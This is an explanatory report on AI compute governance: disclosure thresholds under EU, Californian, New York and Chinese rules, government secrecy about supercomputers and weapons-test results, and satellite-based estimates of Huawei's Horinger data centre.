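Under China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The rules have no compute threshold. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, publishes lists of the registered services and the companies behind them.

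Inspectors can ask for much more, including the sources, size and type of the training data and an explanation of how the algorithm works. Chinese officials could therefore obtain the missing token count for Kimi K3, though it is not public whether they have asked for it. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential.

### What OpenAI has to disclose about Astra

Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is well above all these thresholds, so Astra is a good test of what developers disclose because of them.

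In the EU, OpenAI has to give the Commission its own compute estimate and, on request, the parameter count, training time and energy use. These would answer most of the questions that outsiders have about the model. The public gets only the summary of training content, with its minimum of 10 trillion tokens. Combining that with Epoch AI's compute estimate gives an upper limit on the number of active parameters:

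9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (6 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³, or 16 trillion parameters

That is more than the 10 trillion *total* parameters that Astra is rumoured to have, so the summary doesn't even rule out the rumour.

In California, OpenAI must publish its safety plan and a report on Astra, and send the state its risk summaries and any incident reports. New York will impose similar requirements in January. The federal government can ask for information, but Biden's order, which would have required OpenAI to report both the model and the cluster, is no longer in force. The cluster's 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips can each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a combined theoretical speed of 2.5 × 10²⁰, two and a half times the order's reporting threshold. China's rules don't apply to Astra, because OpenAI doesn't offer its services there.

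### Is compute a good test of risk?

The European and American laws all use training compute to decide which models need attention. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that this is a mistake, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. One of her examples is Meta's small Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. By the usual rule, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a fifth of the 3.8 × 10²⁴ or so that Falcon took.

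Hooker also objected to fixed compute thresholds. If governments must use compute, she would prefer a threshold that is adjusted to the models released each year and combined with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds two months earlier in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), while conceding part of this criticism. They called compute a crude measure of risk that should be used only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of what the model can do should then determine which precautions it needs. Compute suits the first step because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. It is also easy to measure, and hard to reduce without making the model less capable. Filtering this way spares small companies and universities most of the paperwork.

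Hooker's examples are a strong argument against assuming that a model is safe because it falls below a compute threshold. They are a weaker argument against using the threshold to decide which models to examine first, since the most capable models each year have usually been among those trained with the most compute. But the threshold still has to catch most of the models it is meant to catch, and this is becoming harder.

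#### Better algorithms

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order would have needed about 3 × 10²⁴ by December 2026:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³·¹ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below even the EU's threshold, yet the main complaint about that threshold is that it now covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it, and that experts and EU governments had called for an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

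The two problems call for opposite changes to the threshold, so no single number can address both. The threshold should rise as training runs grow if it is meant to watch the most advanced models, but fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to catch any model with abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its frontier models used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, which shows that the American threshold can already miss leading models. If the company counts compute the way California does, those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic must still follow the law for any model that used more, and it can voluntarily publish the same documents for the others. The California Legislature anticipated a similar problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day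 pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

#### Distillation

A developer can also get a capable model cheaply by distilling a stronger one. Suppose that a model with 500 billion active parameters, which took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, writes 2 trillion tokens of private text. A new model with 50 billion active parameters then trains on nothing else:

writing: 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

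learning: 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Under the Commission's rules, the new model counts as having used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold. If the text had been publicly available, only 6 × 10²³ FLOP would count. In June 2025, New York's legislature tried to deal with this by passing a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million.

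The Commission's choice is defensible. A parent model may belong to another company that keeps its training compute secret, and many models train partly on text that other models generated. Counting every parent's training compute would put huge numbers of small models over the threshold.

#### Reinforcement learning and run time

Reinforcement learning is less of a problem, because the EU and California both count its compute toward their thresholds. The difficulties are mostly practical. A developer may keep training a model after its release, so the total compute can pass a threshold months later, and the developer has to track everything the model generated during training.

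Neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model can do much better by working through a question at length, but this adds nothing to its training compute. Each long answer costs money, which limits how widely people can use this approach, but a government or a rich criminal group might need only a few very good answers.

The European Commission can partly close all of these gaps by designating a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. Hooker's objection is therefore less damaging to the EU's law than to California's, which gives officials no such power. But the power only helps if the Commission uses it, and in February 2026 the Commission postponed work on detailed criteria for designating models and on a standard method for measuring energy use, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission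 sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It can still apply the general criteria already in the Act, which include a model's number of parameters, the size of its training data and its number of users.

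## What do governments keep secret about their own AI computing?

Governments keep some of their fastest computers off public lists, classify the work done on others, and publish little about how AI models perform in tests of weapons knowledge. No public evidence shows that any government has trained a model larger than the leading commercial ones. A computing system bigger than the companies' largest would be very hard to hide. But public data can't rule out a secret one the size of the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra, at least in the United States.

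### A list that owners choose to join

The best-known record of government computers is the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers that began in 1993. Entry is voluntary. The organisers ask owners for a machine's location, processors and memory, and for its result on a test called Linpack (TOP500, 2026). They contact a random sample of sites to check the details, and they can remove an entry.

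In Linpack, a computer solves a huge set of simultaneous equations using 64-bit numbers, as TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ operations, so dividing that number by the time taken gives the speed. China's LineShine, which leads the list at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, could solve 20 million equations in about 40 minutes:

⅔ × (2 × 10⁷)³ ≈ 5.3 × 10²¹ operations

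5.3 × 10²¹ ÷ (2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) ≈ 2,400 s

Companies rarely enter their largest machines in the Linpack ranking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) explains that a run takes computers and engineers away from profitable work and gives competitors information. Microsoft did enter Eagle, which scored 0.56 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) with 14,400 H100 chips. At the same speed per chip, the 200,000 chips in xAI's first Colossus data centre in March 2025 would score about 7.8 exaflop/s, more than three times LineShine's result. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told reporters that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered (The Express Tribune, 2026).

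Linpack is also a poor test of AI computing, which uses less precise numbers. On a mixed-precision version of the test, LineShine came only fourth, with 7.9 exaflop/s, while the American machine El Capitan came first with 16.7.

### China's missing machines

LineShine entered the TOP500 list in June 2026, more than 20% ahead of El Capitan. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes it as a previously unlisted system and the first Chinese system to lead the list since 2017. But China had probably passed one exaflop/s five years earlier, on two machines that have never appeared on the list: the new Sunway (also called OceanLight) in Qingdao and Tianhe-3 in Guangzhou.

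Outsiders know about these supercomputers largely because scientists who used them wanted credit for their research. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), which won the Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing, describes a simulation of a quantum computer on the new Sunway. Its largest experiment used 107,520 processors with 390 processing elements each, or 41,932,800 elements in all. The BaGuaLu team also used the new Sunway for its 174-trillion-parameter system. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) describes running language models on the processor design behind Tianhe-3.

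Research papers also give theoretical peak speeds, which outsiders can compare with their own estimates:

| Machine | Peak speed in a 2026 research paper | Peak speed, outside estimate | Linpack speed, outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Sunway | 1.5 exaflop/s | None given | 1.22 exaflop/s |
| Tianhe-3 | 1.6 exaflop/s | 2.05 exaflop/s | 1.57 exaflop/s |

The research figures come from *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of steel in nuclear reactors. The outside estimates come from Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*. Morgan gives the new Sunway's Linpack speed in "petaflops", which is a thousand times too low and evidently a slip. The numbers for Tianhe-3 in *Unfolding an Atomistic World* are slightly inconsistent. It lists "more than 110,000" nodes of up to 11.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, but 110,000 of them would reach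 only about 1.3 exaflop/s, and reaching 1.6 would take 139,000. Even so, all the figures for Tianhe-3 are within a factor of two of each other, a narrower range than for most estimates of closed AI models.

Nobody has published an official Linpack result for either machine. In November 2021 The Next Platform reported that both had passed one exaflop/s in tests that March, and said it had first heard this off the record from a contact at a Chinese facility. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the benchmark and co-founded the list, said in 2022 that their performance "remains a mystery" without submitted results.

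### Why China stayed away, and why it came back

China's most likely motive for secrecy is fear of American export controls, although it has never officially said so. In 2015, when the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 led the list, the US government stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade it, saying it believed the machine was used in nuclear weapons work. In 2019 the United States restricted sales to two of China's main supercomputer developers. In April 2021, a month after the reported Linpack runs, it added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to its export blacklist.

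People close to the project have given similar explanations. A Chinese scientist, who was not authorised to speak and asked not to be named, said institutions had "indefinitely halted" sending data because of trade frictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. Dongarra has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Ling's *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports that he also suggested a Chinese machine in first place might provoke more restrictions.

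The controls of April 2021 can't be the whole explanation. The Next Platform's contact was already unhappy that month that the work would go unrecognised, which suggests that officials had decided on secrecy early, perhaps before the tests. The earlier restrictions could explain that decision. Some supercomputing specialists also suggested that China didn't want to take first place only to lose it within months to the American machine Frontier. All these explanations could be true, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

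Sources disagree about when China withdrew from the list. Tom's Hardware says around 2021, Pilz and colleagues say 2022, and The Express Tribune says 2023. The withdrawal was probably gradual. In mid-2022 China still had 173 machines listed, more than any other country, but its newest and fastest were missing.

Publicity was less of a risk for LineShine because the United States had fewer supplies left to cut off. The centre in Shenzhen that runs it has been on the American blacklist since 2021, and the machine uses Chinese-designed processors. According to Tom's Hardware, the developers reportedly built it without public money. TOP500 (2026) noted in November 2026 that no other big Chinese system had been reported, so this one entry doesn't mean that China has become open about its computing.

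### Classified computing in the United States

The American government publishes the speed of some machines but classifies the work they do. For example, anyone can look up the speed, core count and energy efficiency of El Capitan, a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its main work is classified and consists of simulating nuclear weapons, which the United States has not tested with an explosion since 1992. A smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, handles unclassified research. The organisers of HPCG, a supercomputer benchmark, expect entries from classified sites, since their submission form offers "Classified" as a type of site.

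Intelligence agencies reveal much less. There is no public inventory of the National Security Agency's computers, though contracts give some hints. In 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to supply the agency with high-performance computing for AI and data analysis. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. That is enough to power over 900,000 H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each. But the plan covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work, and Amazon hasn't said how it will divide the capacity among them.

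Military contracts with AI companies are also only partly public. In mid-2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's contract committed only about $2 million at the start. The public notice gave its maximum value, a completion date of July 2026 and the broad purpose of developing prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", but not which models the military would use or for what tasks. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to provide models on the department's classified networks, it published only excerpts from the contract.

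These contracts are too small to pay for a secret rival to Astra. If a company spent the full $200 million on H100s at $2 an hour and ran them at 40% utilisation, it could do:

10⁸ hours × 3,600 s × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 15% of the estimate for Astra. The money far more likely pays for adapting existing models and connecting them to military systems.

The laws that make companies report on their models don't make governments disclose their own AI computing. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

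### Why governments withhold test results

Governments also test companies' models for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Anthropic has said it does not publish the results.

A company can't easily do this testing alone, because the information needed to judge an answer about bomb design is secret. American law treats such information as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so a correct design that a model worked out by itself could be classified too.

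Published test results could help an adversary even if they left out the model's answers. Suppose testers reported that a model was no help with four of the five steps in growing a dangerous virus but could correct mistakes in the fifth. A terrorist group stuck on that step would learn which model to ask. Publishing a model's failures can also reveal information, because a list of its mistakes would show what the testers know to be true.

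Results of cyber tests go out of date faster but can be just as sensitive. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, anyone who reads about it can exploit it until the maker fixes it. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to report such flaws or keep them for its own spying. A full list of the flaws a model found could therefore expose some that an intelligence agency hopes to use.

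These reasons justify withholding questions, answers and detailed findings, but they are weaker reasons for withholding overall scores. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute published results for five models, including tests of chemistry, biology and hacking, but identified the models only by colours. In 2025 Anthropic announced that a filter it had developed with the nuclear agency could tell worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. Neither disclosure would help a weapon-builder much, but outsiders can't check the figures without the questions.

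Secrecy can also spare an agency or a company embarrassment. Governments choose which test results to publish, so the published results are not a random sample. In 2025, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding may well be accurate.

### What a satellite can see at Horinger

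A government can keep a computer off a list, but satellites can photograph the buildings, power and cooling equipment that a large AI data centre needs. One of China's largest data centres for AI belongs to Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI researchers Cottier and Bye estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's.

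The researchers began by examining the roofs of the campus in Inner Mongolia, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They left out the northern zone because its buildings have far fewer cooling towers, and AI servers give off more than ten times as much heat as ordinary servers in the same space. From the size and number of cooling units on four buildings in the other zones, they estimated that the buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

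Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also looks for signs in satellite images that the equipment was running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans have coloured ghost images, because the satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades moved in between. The report uses such signs to date when each building started operating, and counts three of the four as in operation. It also assumes that only about 76% of the racks are occupied, based on a reported rate for the wider area. This gives 170 megawatts in use.

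No image shows which chips are inside. The researchers inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents, plus a little for the older chips

The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, and the 7% figure will quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's late-November figure for Colossus 2 would make Horinger about 5.5% as large, or 2.4% to 9.6% across the interval. The conclusion that Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity therefore looks quite safe.

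The estimate for Horinger would be less reliable if the chips there were not Huawei's. If they were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and each used as much power as those at the Texas site where OpenAI trained Astra, 170 megawatts would run about 83,000 of them. That is equal to about 206,000 H100s, two and a half times the estimate, and the buildings could look much the same from above. There is no sign that Huawei is using Nvidia chips at Horinger, and its documents describe servers of its own design. But a government that had smuggled in chips for a secret project would be unlikely to publish documents describing its servers.

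Horinger was never a secret. Officials held a ceremony when land clearing began, and the local government announced when one building passed its completion checks. Satellite images can confirm or correct public statements like these, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one way to monitor future AI agreements. The images can't show who uses a building, whether its chips are used to train a model or to run one, or how large that model is. Finding an unannounced site is also harder than measuring a known one. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a military site might well be elsewhere.

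### Could a government have a larger secret model?

The known government machines are much too slow to train a model like Astra in a reasonable time. The table shows how long each would take to perform the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The times for El Capitan and LineShine are based on their speed on the mixed-precision benchmark, which probably overstates how fast they would train a model. The times for the others assume 40% of theoretical speed.

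| System | Owner | Speed used (FLOP/s) | Time for Astra's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |
| Horinger | Huawei | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 11 months |
| El Capitan | US government | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 years |
| LineShine | Shenzhen supercomputing centre | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 years |
| New Sunway | Qingdao supercomputing centre | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 12.5 years |

Companies overtook governments in AI computing only recently. In a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities owned about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, a difference that compounds to eightfold in six years. The most expensive government machines,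 El Capitan and Frontier, cost about $600 million each, compared with $7 billion for the first Colossus.

However, the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a secret machine wouldn't be in it. The 80% figure is good evidence about the systems that governments acknowledge, but much weaker evidence about any they keep secret. Ownership also doesn't reliably show who uses a machine, because governments can rent machines from companies.

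#### Chips, power and people

Chip supply limits what a government could hide, especially in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the country's total computing capacity, 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The first adds up chips, including smuggled ones and rented foreign capacity. The second is based on a guess at how much computing China's AI services need, and its author calls it less precise. By either estimate, a secret system the size of Colossus 2 would use more than half of that capacity. China can't easily add much capacity with its own chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with smuggled memory chips.

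An American project would be easier to hide among the country's other computers. The cluster that trained Astra was equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's median estimates, five American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a hidden cluster of Astra's size would have added only about 4%. The uncertainty about OpenAI's capacity alone is more than three times the size of such a cluster.

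Such a cluster would need over 200 megawatts for its computing equipment. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how Epoch AI looks for such sites using satellite images and building permits. A government could avoid attention by using part of a commercial data centre or a military base that already has a large power supply. It would also have to keep expanding the cluster to keep pace with the largest known AI data centre, whose capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A secret machine that matched the June 2025 record of about 300,000 H100-equivalents would now have only a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity.

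Staff may be harder to hide than chips. Few people have worked on very large training runs, and most of them work for companies whose pay the American government can't match. Most federal salaries were capped at about $195,000 in 2025, while AI companies were offering some researchers many millions of dollars. A government could pay contractors more, but if dozens of well-known researchers left for an unnamed project, their colleagues would notice.

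#### What the money could buy

Money would be less of an obstacle. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a training run of Astra's size would cost about $1.3 billion in chip time. That is a little over 1% of the roughly $106 billion the US government spent on intelligence in 2024, and the government publishes the total but not how the agencies divide it. Buying a cluster would cost more, perhaps $9 billion at the first Colossus's price per chip, and would be harder to hide.

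A government has little reason to train a model from scratch when it can adapt a company's model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for research that includes nuclear security. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security customers and said these models refused less often when working with classified material. Agencies can also train open-weight models such as Kimi K3 on secret documents without telling the developer.

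Secret models in this sense certainly exist. Some are probably better than any public model at particular jobs, such as interpreting intercepted messages, because governments have data that companies lack. They wouldn't need more parameters or training compute than a commercial model to do this. The contracts suggest that the American military had no better general-purpose model of its own in 2025, although it might have signed them as cover or to have a second source.

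It seems unlikely that a government has trained a model larger than Astra entirely by itself, and even less likely in China than in the United States. If a larger secret model exists, a company probably built it. Companies test models for months before releasing them, and under agreements signed in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic give US government testers access to major new models before their public release.

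A government might hide a better training method more easily than a large computer. In the early 1970s, British intelligence mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. The work took a few people and almost no equipment. Academics soon discovered it independently, but the British government did not reveal the earlier work until 1997. If a government found a way to cut training compute tenfold, El Capitan could train a model equivalent to Astra in a little over two months, and its cooling towers would look no different. There is no sign of such a method, and companies now employ many of the people most likely to find one.
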